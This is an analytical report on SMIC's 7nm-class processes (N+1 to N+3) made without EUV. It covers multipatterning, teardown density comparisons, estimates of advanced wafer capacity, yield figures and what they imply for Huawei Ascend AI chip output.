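# SMIC's 7nm and 5nm-class chip production under export controls: capacity, yields and AI chip supply

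## How does SMIC make 7nm-class chips without EUV, and is its newest process really 5nm?

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms. It is the main domestic supplier of advanced chips to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company behind the Kirin phone processors and Ascend AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel all use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print their most advanced chips, but SMIC works without it because export controls keep the machines out of China. SMIC publishes no output or yield figures for its best processes, and much of what outsiders know comes from analysts who remove chips from Huawei phones and cut them open.

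Huawei turned to SMIC because export controls cut it off from TSMC in late 2020. Until then, its design arm, HiSilicon, had been one of TSMC's largest customers and among the first on its 5nm process, according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei then used Qualcomm processors limited to 4G in its flagship phones until late 2023, when it switched back to a Kirin chip, made by SMIC.

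### From design to package

HiSilicon supplies a chip design, and SMIC turns each layer into a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. A scanner projects the pattern onto a wafer, a 300 mm silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the exposed pattern into the material below, deposit new material and polish it flat, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) counted more than 60 lithography layers in SMIC's 7nm process in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*. The full process has hundreds of steps, according to *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* by TechInsights, a Canadian teardown laboratory.

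A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, the rectangular pieces that each hold one copy of the circuit. Huawei's Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm², so a wafer has room for roughly 450 of them. Some will have defects or run too slowly, and the share that works well enough to sell is the yield. Good dies go into packages. In a phone, the memory sits on top of the processor. In most AI chips, one or more large logic dies sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data far faster than ordinary memory. SMIC makes the logic dies for Ascend chips.

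A "node" is a generation of manufacturing process. Labels such as "7nm" are names and don't have to match any measurement on the chip. On SMIC's newest process, for example, the transistor gates sit 57 nm apart. People can therefore still disagree about what to call a chip after two competent laboratories have measured it.

### Printing lines finer than the scanner can

The smallest feature a scanner can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

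CD = k1 × λ / NA

ASML, the Dutch company that builds the leading lithography machines, defines CD as the smallest feature size, λ as the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, as how much of that light the optics collect. The coefficient k1 depends on the manufacturing process and physically cannot go below 0.25.

SMIC's best scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm and have an NA of 1.35. According to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, an NA above 1 is possible only because a film of water fills the gap between lens and wafer. For a row of parallel lines, the formula gives a minimum width of 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, for each line or gap. The pitch, the distance from one line to the next, is twice that, so a single exposure cannot print a pitch below about 71.5 nm.

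Real machines fall slightly short of the theoretical limit. Laser Focus World's *Production optical lithography equipment accomplishes the seemingly impossible* (2008) described an ASML immersion scanner with a resolution of 38 nm, which is a 76 nm pitch. The comfortable pitch in production is nearer 80 nm. This fits Ahmad and Wagner's measurement of 80 to 82 nm in the middle wiring layers of the SMIC-made Kirin 9030, where designers aim for the limit of a single DUV exposure. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so even with the smaller NA of 0.33 on standard EUV machines, the same formula gives a limit near 10 nm, or a pitch of about 20 nm.

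The tightest layers on SMIC's newest process have a pitch of about 32 nm, less than half of what its scanners can print in one go. SMIC closes that gap with multipatterning, which builds one dense layer out of several coarser operations. The basic version is self-aligned double patterning (SADP):

1. The scanner prints parallel lines at a pitch it can manage, say 80 nm, and an etch copies them into a sacrificial material. These temporary lines are the mandrels.
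2. A deposition tool coats everything with a thin, even film.
3. An etch aimed straight down strips the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on both sidewalls of every mandrel. What remains are the spacers.
4. A further etch removes the mandrels. Two spacers now stand where each mandrel stood, so the pitch is 40 nm.
5. The spacers serve as the stencil for etching the real layer, and extra "cut" exposures remove lines, or pieces of lines, that the circuit does not need.

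The method is self-aligned because the thickness of the film sets the position of the new lines, so no second exposure has to land exactly between the lines of the first. Quadruple patterning (SAQP) uses the spacers as new mandrels and repeats steps 2 to 4, which divides the original pitch by four.

SMIC's transistors are FinFETs, in which current flows through thin upright fins of silicon. In the Kirin 9030's processor cores, Ahmad and Wagner found pairs of fins about 32 nm apart, with wider gaps between the pairs that alternated between 78 and 88 nm. The fins in the neighbouring memory cells repeat in a more complex sequence. A single printed pattern with a 128 nm pitch, divided by four, accounts for both arrangements by giving a 32 nm grid across the whole die. Double patterning with two different mandrel pitches, 110 and 120 nm, could also have produced the processor cores' fins, but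 it would be an odd and complicated method, and the memory cells rule it out. An unbroken 32 nm grid would put about seven fins into the height of one logic cell, but the cells have four, so further cuts must remove the rest.

The same reasoning applies to the wiring. Chipmakers number the metal layers upwards from M0, just above the transistors. M1 and M2 have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which double patterning can produce by halving starting pitches of 76 and 80 nm. M0, at 32.5 nm, would need a starting pitch of 65 nm, which is below the physical limit for a single exposure, so SMIC has to start at 130 nm and halve the pitch twice.

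Each extra patterning cycle occupies deposition and etching machines, and each cut mask needs another pass through a scanner, so a factory gets fewer wafers out of the same equipment. Every added step can also create defects. Alignment gets harder because a cut has to remove one line without touching a neighbour 32 nm away. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* gives an alignment accuracy of 1.6 nm for the ASML scanner approved for sale to China, against less than 1 nm for the newest DUV model. Small errors in the mandrels or the film carry through to the final lines. Ahmad and Wagner read M0 line widths as alternating between roughly 21.5 and 24 nm. The M0 trenches narrow towards the bottom more than those in M1 or M2, partly by design and partly because of the tight pitch.

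In 2023, Patel and colleagues estimated that making a 5nm-class process without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60%. Lithography was about 30% of the total cost, so the whole process would cost around 20% more, before any loss of yield. They made this projection before anyone had seen such a process.

### Three generations, dated by teardown

SMIC's 7nm-class processes are called N+1, N+2 and N+3. The first came to light in 2022, when TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported that a cryptocurrency mining chip appeared to use SMIC 7nm technology. A later TechInsights report names the process as N+1.

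The 7nm label was disputed even then. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, noted that the gates and M2 wires had the same spacing as on TSMC's 10nm process, and that the fins were spaced more loosely than TSMC's. But SMIC's cells were shorter than those of TSMC or Samsung at 10nm, and SMIC packed them closer together with a layout technique that Samsung had used at 10nm and TSMC had not. The result was 89 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), very similar to the first 7nm processes of both rivals. Jones settled on 7nm "class", which seems right. SMIC's later processes also combined ordinary pitches with aggressive layout.

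SMIC's N+2 process appeared in September 2023 in the Kirin 9000s, the chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights identified the process by measuring the chip's features, which were finer than in SMIC's 14nm process and coarser than in any 5nm process it had measured. The pitches of the gates, fins and lower wires matched 7nm. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported that the Kirin 9030, used in the Mate 80 series, was made on N+3.

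N+3 still seems to be the newest process SMIC ships. Huawei's latest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro from October 2026, bonds two dies face to face. The video channel Geekerwan took the chip apart and concluded that the compute die is made on N+3 and the second die on N+2, according to Bùi in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the nodes.

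### Is N+3 a 5nm process?

People were already calling SMIC's N+3 process 5nm before anyone had measured it. In 2023, Patel and colleagues expected it to be a "true 5nm" process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, arriving in 2025 or 2026. It arrived when they expected, but TechInsights found it "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes, though a meaningful improvement on N+2. Only TechInsights subscribers can see the figures behind that judgement.

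Ahmad and Wagner published their density estimates in June 2026. They use the Bohr metric, which averages the transistor densities of two common circuit cells, weighting a simple logic gate (NAND) at 60% and a storage element (scan flip-flop) at 40%. They put N+3 at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), against 107.7 for TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process that they measured in a cheap MediaTek phone chip. They put TSMC's 5nm process, N5, at about 138 on the same scale, so N+3 would need roughly 22% more transistors in the same area to match it.

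The area of a logic circuit depends mainly on the distance between gates, called the gate pitch, and the height of a standard cell, the basic building block of the layout. Between N+2 and its newest process, SMIC cut the gate pitch from 63 to 57 nm and the cell height from 252 to 228 nm. Both fell by 9.5%, so the same logic takes up about 18% less area (0.905 × 0.905 = 0.82). Huawei's mid-sized processor core, whose architecture barely changed, shrank by a similar amount, about 22%. The extra reduction probably came from better layout.

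| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | SMIC N+4 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 | 54 |
| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 | 198 |
| M0 pitch (nm) | about 40 | 32.5 | about 40 | not given |
| M1 pitch (nm) | 42 | 38 | 57 | 36 |
| M2 pitch (nm) | 42 | 40 | about 40 | about 35 |
| Density, Bohr metric (MTr/mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 | 137.8 |

Most of the figures come from Ahmad and Wagner. Some N+2 pitches are calculated from the percentage changes they report, and the N+2 density by scaling the N+3 density by area. The N+4 column assumes SMIC keeps its present ratio of M1 wires to gates.

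The teardown drew attention because SMIC's M0 pitch, at 32.5 nm, is tighter than the 36 nm in Panther Lake, the processor Intel ships on 18A, its most advanced process. Yet N+3 has 38% fewer transistors per square millimetre than 18A's dense cell library. M0 only connects points inside a cell, so a finer M0 pitch makes the chip denser only if it makes the cell smaller. SMIC tightened M0 by 19%, but the cell height fell by half as much, partly because N+3 fits five M0 wires between the power lines of each cell where N+2 had four. M2, which carries signals from cell to cell, is no finer than on N6, and M3 is slightly coarser. Intel can use a looser M0 because it delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves the wiring on the front free for signals.

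The difference in cell height, 228 nm against 240 nm, accounts for all of N+3's 5% density lead over TSMC's N6. SMIC made its cells shorter by placing the contact to each gate directly above the active transistor, whereas N6 places it to one side. The two processes reach about the same density, but SMIC's needs quadruple patterning in wiring where TSMC's needs only double patterning.

Huawei's own density figures are higher than SemiAnalysis's because Huawei calculates density differently, though the two agree on the chips' dimensions. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026), a paper by the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, reports a 55% increase in density on the company's 2026 phone chip without a new process, starting from 155 MTr/mm² for the Kirin 9030 Pro. That starting figure would put N+3 well beyond TSMC's N5, but the paper calculates density as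 2 divided by the product of gate pitch and cell height. With the teardown's dimensions, this formula gives 154 MTr/mm² for N+3 and 126 for N+2. He Tingbo also gave 126 for the earlier generation in a May 2026 speech, as quoted by Lin in *Huawei proposes "Tau scaling law" to extend chip advances beyond Moore's law*.

Huawei's formula assumes two transistors at every gate position, but real cells leave some positions empty to isolate one cell from the next. A NAND gate, for example, has four transistors but takes up three positions, so its density is two thirds of what the formula gives. He also notes that Kirin designs use only 68% of the available area.

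Huawei's figure of 238 MTr/mm² for the 2026 chip counts the transistors in two stacked layers but divides by the area of only one, so it isn't directly comparable with single-layer densities. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same method to a stacked AMD AI chip made on TSMC processes and got 460 MTr/mm².

Huawei does not claim that its manufacturing has moved past 7nm in the conventional sense. *绝境突围的麒麟芯片* (吕, 2026), a Chinese article on the Kirin chips, quotes He Tingbo as saying that shrinking beyond what the industry calls the 7nm node requires EUV, which Huawei cannot obtain. Based on the published measurements, "third-generation 7nm" describes N+3 better than "5nm" does, and "6nm-class" would also be fair.

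Density is also the measure on which SMIC compares best. In Ahmad and Wagner's figures, Apple's low-power core delivers 20% more integer performance than the Kirin 9030 Pro's fastest core while drawing 1 W, compared with 4.5 W for the Kirin core. The gap comes partly from Apple's better core design and partly from TSMC's newer process, and the figures don't show how much each contributes.

### What N+4 would take

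Ahmad and Wagner also sketch a hypothetical N+4. Returning to four M0 wires per cell would reduce the cell height to 198 nm, and the gate pitch could shrink to 54 nm, a pitch Intel nearly reached without EUV on its 10nm process. Together, these changes would give a density of 137.8 MTr/mm², which would be 5nm-class.

The main difficulty is the wiring, where the M2 pitch would have to shrink to about 35 nm and the M1 pitch to 36 nm. Double patterning would then need starting pitches of 70 and 72 nm, at or below the limit of a single exposure, so both layers would probably have to move to quadruple patterning. SMIC could relax the M1 pitch to 54 nm by giving each gate a single M1 wire, but it would lose routing flexibility. No single step looks impossible, but together they make N+4 a harder jump than the one from N+2 to N+3, likely slower and more expensive, with less room for error. The projection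 has no date and doesn't show that SMIC has chosen this path.

### What a teardown cannot settle

A chip taken from a phone on sale is very good evidence that a process exists and is shipping, and of its dimensions, within the error of measuring a few cross-sections. It is weaker evidence of how SMIC made the chip. Ahmad and Wagner can tell double from quadruple patterning in a cross-section, but they do not try to determine the wavelength of light used, so the claim that N+3 uses no EUV rests on SMIC not having the machines.

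Analysts can't reliably determine volume, yield or cost from a single die, though they do try to infer yield. In 2023 Patel and colleagues cited the clean, uniform look of N+2's transistors and lower wiring as one sign of good yield, but acknowledged that none of their evidence was conclusive. A TechInsights analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* expected "significant yield challenges" on N+3 because of its tight metal pitch. In March 2026 TechInsights predicted in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* that low yields would rule out N+3 for large AI dies, based on the limits of DUV and the newness of the process. Nobody outside SMIC and its customers has published a count of good and bad dies on an N+3 wafer.

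## How many advanced wafers can SMIC make each month?

Estimates for 2026 range from fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month for all of China to 60,000 for SMIC alone. SMIC's accounts give a single capacity figure for all its factories, old and new, so they don't show how many advanced wafers it can make. The estimates come from unnamed sources or analysts' models and measure different things.

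### What SMIC discloses

SMIC had capacity for 1,116,800 wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026 and used 97.3% of it, according to *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. SMIC counts capacity in "standard logic 8-inch equivalents", which lets it combine its older 8-inch lines with its 12-inch (300 mm) ones. A 12-inch wafer has (12/8)² = 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, and SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) uses the same factor. Dividing by 2.25 gives about 496,000 12-inch equivalents a month.

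Outsiders count SMIC's advanced wafers in 12-inch units, while SMIC reports its total capacity of 1.1 million wafers a month in 8-inch equivalents. An estimate of 20,000 advanced wafers a month therefore equals 45,000 in SMIC's unit, or 4% of its capacity, and an estimate of 60,000 equals 135,000, or 12%. Dividing 60,000 by 1.1 million without converting makes the share look less than half as large as it is.

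SMIC's accounts have no breakdown by node. In its second-quarter results, SMIC (2026) split its revenue by region, application and wafer size. The applications are smartphones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connected devices, and industrial and automotive, with no line for AI or data centres. 凤凰网 calculates that revenue from smartphone wafers fell about 10% in the year to the third quarter, to roughly $440 million, while revenue from computers and tablets grew by about 60%. This is weak evidence of a shift of advanced wafers from phone chips to AI chips, because SMIC doesn't say where it books AI processors and the smartphone line includes cheap chips from older processes.

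SMIC's revenue loosely limits how many advanced wafers it could be selling. The 12-inch lines brought in about $2.4 billion in the third quarter. If SMIC sold 60,000 advanced wafers a month at $10,000 each, they would account for $1.8 billion of that quarter's revenue, which seems too much for a company that mostly makes older chips. At $5,000 each, they would bring in $0.9 billion, which could easily fit within the total. Both prices are illustrative, and without a real one, the accounts can't be used to rule out any of the published estimates.

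SMIC reported that its monthly capacity grew by the equivalent of 18,250 8-inch wafers, or about 8,100 12-inch wafers, between the first and second quarters of 2026. This matches the roughly 8,000 wafers of new 12-inch capacity that management gave for the quarter, according to the industry site AnySilicon. SMIC added about 9,000 more in the third quarter. At that pace, it would add about 34,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity in a year, across all its process nodes.

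### The outside estimates

The earliest figures in the table below come from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The paper relied heavily on unnamed industry and government sources. It put SMIC's 7nm production at 20,000 wafers a month, all from SN2, a Shanghai plant that had been making 7nm chips since July 2021. Sources told CSIS that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 a month by the end of 2025.

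Six months later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave what they called a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below, with forecasts to 2027, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report for SemiAnalysis. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published much lower current figures and much higher targets, which the market research firm TrendForce summarised in *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The summary doesn't give a time period for its wafer figures, but they only make sense as monthly figures, since 20,000 wafers a year would be the output of a pilot line.

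| Source and date | Wafers per month | What it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | 20,000 | SMIC, 7nm | Production at the time |
| CSIS, March 2025 | 50,000 by end-2025 | SMIC, 7nm | Target |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 by end-2025 | SMIC, 7nm and below | Capacity, estimated |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC, 7nm and below | Capacity, forecast |
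| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | At most 20,000 | SMIC wafers for Ascend chips only | Baseline scenario |
| Nikkei via TrendForce, February 2026 | Fewer than 20,000 | All of China, 7nm and possibly 5nm-class | Output at the time |
| Nikkei via TrendForce, February 2026 | 100,000 within one to two years | All of China, 7nm and possibly 5nm-class | Output target |
| Nikkei via TrendForce, February 2026 | 500,000 more by 2030 | All of China, advanced chips | Capacity target |

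The number 20,000 refers to three different things here: SMIC's 7nm production around the start of 2025, a ceiling on China's advanced output a year later, and the maximum allocated to Ascend chips in SemiAnalysis's baseline scenario. Any of these could be mistaken for SMIC's capacity if quoted without its label.

### Why the figures differ

Estimates differ partly because they include different processes. CSIS's figures cover only 7nm, while SemiAnalysis's also cover N+3. Some published totals include 14nm as well. For example, CSIS mentions 85,000 wafers a month across SN2 and its neighbour SN1, but that is a limit for all FinFET production, and SN1 mainly makes 14nm chips. Even within "7nm and below", the mix affects how many wafers SMIC can make, because N+3 requires extra patterning and so the same machines produce fewer wafers.

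The larger difference is between capacity and output. A newly installed machine adds nothing to output until engineers have tuned it and customers have approved the chips it helps make. SMIC told investors in August 2026 that it would speed up the qualification of newly added capacity, so some of its capacity was evidently not yet in full use. This could explain why SemiAnalysis gave a figure of 45,000 wafers a month for SMIC while Nikkei's sources gave fewer than 20,000 for all of China.

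SMIC's reported utilisation limits how much of its advanced capacity could have been idle. In the first quarter of 2026, the company used 93.1% of its monthly capacity of 1,078,250 8-inch-equivalent wafers. The unused 6.9% was equivalent to about 33,000 12-inch wafers a month. If SMIC had capacity for 45,000 advanced wafers a month and made fewer than 20,000, its advanced lines would have accounted for at least three quarters of the company's idle capacity. This is possible but seems unlikely, because all its other lines would have had to be about 98% full.

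By the third quarter the idle share was down to 2.7%, or about 13,400 12-inch wafers a month. So if SMIC did reach the 60,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity forecast for 2026 by then, it was making at least 46,000 a month, even if all the idle capacity was advanced. That minimum holds unless SMIC leaves new lines out of its capacity figure until they are qualified. In that case their unused capacity would be missing from both SMIC's total and its idle share, and an analyst who counts installed machines would always count new capacity before SMIC reported it.

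Nikkei's figure may also have been out of date. It is close to what CSIS reported for the period before SMIC's planned expansion, and industry sources can keep repeating a number like that for a long time. Alternatively, the expansion may have gone much more slowly than SMIC hoped.

### How many independent estimates are there?

CSIS's figure of 50,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025 and SemiAnalysis's 45,000 are only 10% apart, but their closeness adds little confidence because neither is a measurement. CSIS's figure is a target that unnamed sources passed on before most of the expansion had happened. SemiAnalysis's is a forecast, published with almost four months of the year left. It is unclear whether SemiAnalysis reached its figure independently or by hearing about the target and marking it down a little.

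CSIS had trouble reconciling the 50,000 target with SN2's planned capacity. SMIC had said it would split the 85,000 wafers a month evenly between the two plants, which leaves about 42,500 for SN2. To reach 50,000, SMIC would have to make 7nm chips at SN1 too or get more out of SN2 than planned. The later forecasts would require even more capacity. At 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, advanced chips would take up nearly all of both plants and leave almost nothing for 14nm, unless SMIC equips another site.

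The forecast for 2026 looks reasonable, though, given SMIC's recent growth. Going from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month would add 15,000, a little under half of what the whole company would add in a year at its 2026 pace. SMIC could also convert older 12-inch lines. But the forecast depends on the starting figure of 45,000, which none of this confirms.

The most reliable figure is probably CSIS's 20,000 wafers a month for the turn of 2025, since it describes production that had already happened, is tied to a named plant and is consistent with Nikkei's later number. SMIC has very likely passed that level, given the machines it was installing then and the capacity it has added since. A fair range for installed capacity in late 2026 is 30,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, with actual output somewhat lower. The upper half of that range is based mostly on SemiAnalysis.

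### Capacity outside SMIC

In early 2025 SN2 was the only plant in China with an active 7nm line, according to CSIS. The national targets reported by Nikkei assume that this will change. TrendForce reports that Hua Hong, which had kept to older processes, is moving into advanced chips under pressure from central and local governments. In southern China, several chipmakers linked to Huawei are also preparing advanced production. PengXinWei is a base for Huawei's chip development and pilot lines, and Dongguan Guangmao Technologies is aiming for chips more advanced than 10nm. These pilot lines and plans are not yet volume production, and TrendForce gives no wafer count for any of these companies.

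SemiAnalysis (Patel and colleagues) expected more from these companies, citing reporting that the fabs it believes Huawei owns and operates could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. At the time, SMIC was still making all of Huawei's high-volume chips. In August 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry. That description doesn't rule out a fab that Huawei runs for itself, which might not count as a foundry. But production on SMIC's scale would be hard to miss, and Nikkei's sources in February described these companies as getting ready.

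Adding the companies together also risks counting the same machines twice. According to CSIS's sources, in early 2025 SMIC took over unused equipment from two chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and from Huawei's fab in Dongguan, and moved it to SN2. An estimate that relied on purchase records for the original buyers and on people at SN2 for SMIC could count those machines under both.

The national targets are very large compared with what SMIC has achieved. Going from under 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a month means adding at least 80,000, which would take SMIC more than two years at its 2026 pace of expansion across all nodes. The goal therefore depends on Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked fabs producing in volume soon. The further 500,000 wafers by 2030 would about equal SMIC's entire current capacity in 12-inch terms, including older processes. TrendForce notes that export controls on equipment make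 it uncertain whether production can grow that much.

### Who gets the wafers

SMIC makes phone processors on the same lines as AI chips, so even a reliable total would not show how many wafers are available for AI chips. According to CSIS, a wafer has room for about 80 dies of the Ascend 910B AI chip or roughly 450 of the Kirin 9030 phone processor. Larger dies are also more likely to contain a defect. Patel and colleagues concluded that phone chips made better business sense for SMIC in 2025 and that Ascend got a relatively small share of SMIC's capacity.

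Huawei has a good deal of room to make more AI chips by making fewer phone chips. Rival phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi can still get processors made at TSMC, so SMIC doesn't need to supply the whole Chinese phone market. SemiAnalysis also believes that Huawei has been getting data-centre processors and networking chips from TSMC through shell companies, which would leave more of SMIC's production lines for Ascend.

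Other AI chip designers depend on the SMIC capacity that Huawei leaves. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei has more leverage over SMIC than any other customer because of its size and its influence with the government, and CSIS concluded that Huawei could restrict the capacity going to domestic competitors such as Cambricon. By July 2026, 15 chipmakers were seeking SMIC's 7nm capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026), which called the limited capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. In August, James reported that SMIC was raising wafer prices and had told customers to expect "fairer pricing". In September, Huawei admitted that its supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

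These reports cast some doubt on SemiAnalysis's expectation in 2025 that memory would replace SMIC as the bottleneck for Ascend by the end of that year, but they don't refute it. Huawei's shortage could come from HBM, and smaller designers could be short of wafers even while Huawei has enough. Competition for wafers also doesn't show how many are available, since 15 companies could compete as hard for 60,000 wafers a month as for 20,000.

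SMIC's public remarks about AI demand are mostly about chips other than AI processors. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes co-chief executive Zhao Haijun on the third quarter. Zhao said the AI-related products that beat expectations included power-management (BCD) chips, specialty memory and controllers, which are used alongside the processors in a data centre. Zhao also said that SMIC had shifted capacity towards Chinese customers because their demand was growing faster. According to Zhao, the prevailing view in the industry is that there will be a severe capacity shortage in 2027 lasting until at least mid-2028, and that computing chips might stay short after that.

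## What share of the chips work, and how many Ascend chips does that allow?

For dies the size of Huawei's Ascend 910B, most published estimates of the share that work fall between 20% and 40%, and the evidence better supports the lower end.

### The published yield figures

Nearly all the figures come from unnamed industry sources, often at second hand. CSIS spoke to such sources itself, as did Reuters in November 2024 (according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025*, 2024) and the Financial Times in February 2025 (according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips*, 2025). Two more figures come from financial analysts, one at Mizuho Securities (cited in TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges*, 2025) and one at TD Cowen (quoted by Lapedus in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*). TechRadar's *This Chinese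 chip giant is boosting production* cites a yield that Bloomberg reported for Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei.

| Date | Source | Product | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Reuters via Trivium China | Ascend 910C | About 20% |
| November 2024 | Trivium China | Ascend 910B | Reportedly 50% |
| February 2025 | Financial Times via TrendForce | Huawei's latest AI chips | Nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier |
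| March 2025 | CSIS | Ascend 910B dies | About 20% fully functional |
| March 2025 | CSIS | 910C packages surviving assembly | About 75% |
| March 2025 | CSIS | Huawei phone processors | 50–70% |
| May 2025 | Mizuho via TechNode | Ascend 910C | About 30% |
| 2025 | TD Cowen via Lapedus | SMIC 7nm, discussing phones | 60–70%, up from under 40% in late 2023 |
| Late 2025 | Bloomberg via TechRadar | Cambricon AI chips | 20% |

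Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a working chip. A manufacturer can sometimes switch off the defective part of a large die and sell a slower chip. CSIS's sources rejected the Financial Times figure and said the yield was still 20%. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources had also counted slower dies, although Huawei's customers have little interest in them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* raised the same ambiguity about an earlier report that four in five 910B dies were defective. This ambiguity could also explain the two figures from November 2024. A 910C contains two 910B dies, so yields of 20% and 50% can't both describe fully working dies of the same design.

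### Why large dies fail more often

Yield falls with die size because defects land on a wafer more or less at random. The simplest model is:

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Multiplying a die's area by the defect density gives its average number of defects, and the exponential of minus that number gives the chance that it has none. Epoch AI, a research institute that published a comparison of Huawei and Nvidia in 2026, assumed a 70% yield for Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone chip. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same density, a 665 mm² Ascend 910B die would have a yield of about 18%.

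This result is close to CSIS's 20%. By the same formula, a 40% yield on the Ascend die would imply a yield of about 83% on the phone chip, well above what either CSIS or TD Cowen reported. The phone figures therefore support the lower Ascend estimate. The check is rough because real defects tend to cluster, leaving more large dies untouched than the formula predicts. Cambricon's 20% yield also suggests that SMIC had not fixed its low yields by late 2025, though Cambricon's dies may differ in size and design.

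For comparison, CSIS reports that about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when the company moved to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020, while Apple's much smaller phone chips had yields above 90%. CSIS blames SMIC's lower yields partly on a shortage of inspection and measurement tools, and partly on low volume, which gives engineers fewer chances to learn from mistakes.

These estimates mostly concern N+2. For 5nm-class production there are only forecasts, and they don't specify a die size. Engineers told Asia Times in 2024 that SMIC might achieve yields of 30 to 40%, and a news article copied to the forum SemiWiki gave an expected yield of around 30%. The lack of firmer figures matters because Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, uses dies made on N+3, the 5nm-class process, according to Epoch AI. TechInsights expected N+3 yields to be too low for large AI dies.

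### What low yield costs

The cost of a working die is the price of the wafer divided by the number of working dies. If a wafer holds 80 Ascend dies and costs an illustrative $10,000, a 20% yield gives 16 working dies at $625 each. A 40% yield gives 32 at about $310 each.

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC also charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for 5nm and 7nm products, and experts told the newspaper that SMIC's 7nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's, according to Asia Times. If the premium applied to each wafer, a working die from SMIC cost more than four times as much as one from TSMC. If it applied to each working chip, the price already included the low yield.

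The Financial Times reported a year later that the improvement to 40% had made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for 60%, according to Tsai and Li in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Even a 20% yield could probably make financial sense for an expensive AI chip, although Tom's Hardware doubted that the yield could be that low because it thought production would not be worthwhile. If each die costs $625 and a quarter of packages fail, the logic dies in a finished 910C would cost about $1,700. Epoch AI assumes a selling price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory. Huawei could therefore have a reason to make the chips even if wafers cost several times as much.

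Lost volume is the bigger problem, since SMIC can't quickly add wafers to replace the bad dies. A packaging failure is even worse, because it can waste two working dies and their memory. Epoch AI values smuggled HBM at $15 a gigabyte. At that price, the 128 GB in a 910C would cost about $1,900, more than its logic dies.

### Why Huawei moved to smaller dies

The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². The table below gives an illustrative estimate of what SMIC could make from 10,000 wafers a month. It assumes 0.26 defects per square centimetre for both chips and CSIS's 75% packaging yield. It also assumes that Huawei tests dies before assembly, so that only working ones go into packages. An H100-equivalent is a chip's on-paper computing power divided by that of Nvidia's H100.

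| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Finished chips per year | 0.64 million | 2.3 million |
| H100-equivalents per year | 0.5 million | 1.1 million |

The 950 uses 40% less silicon than the 910C, but the same wafers produce 3.6 times as many chips. Each 950 has a lower rated speed, so total computing power only slightly more than doubles.

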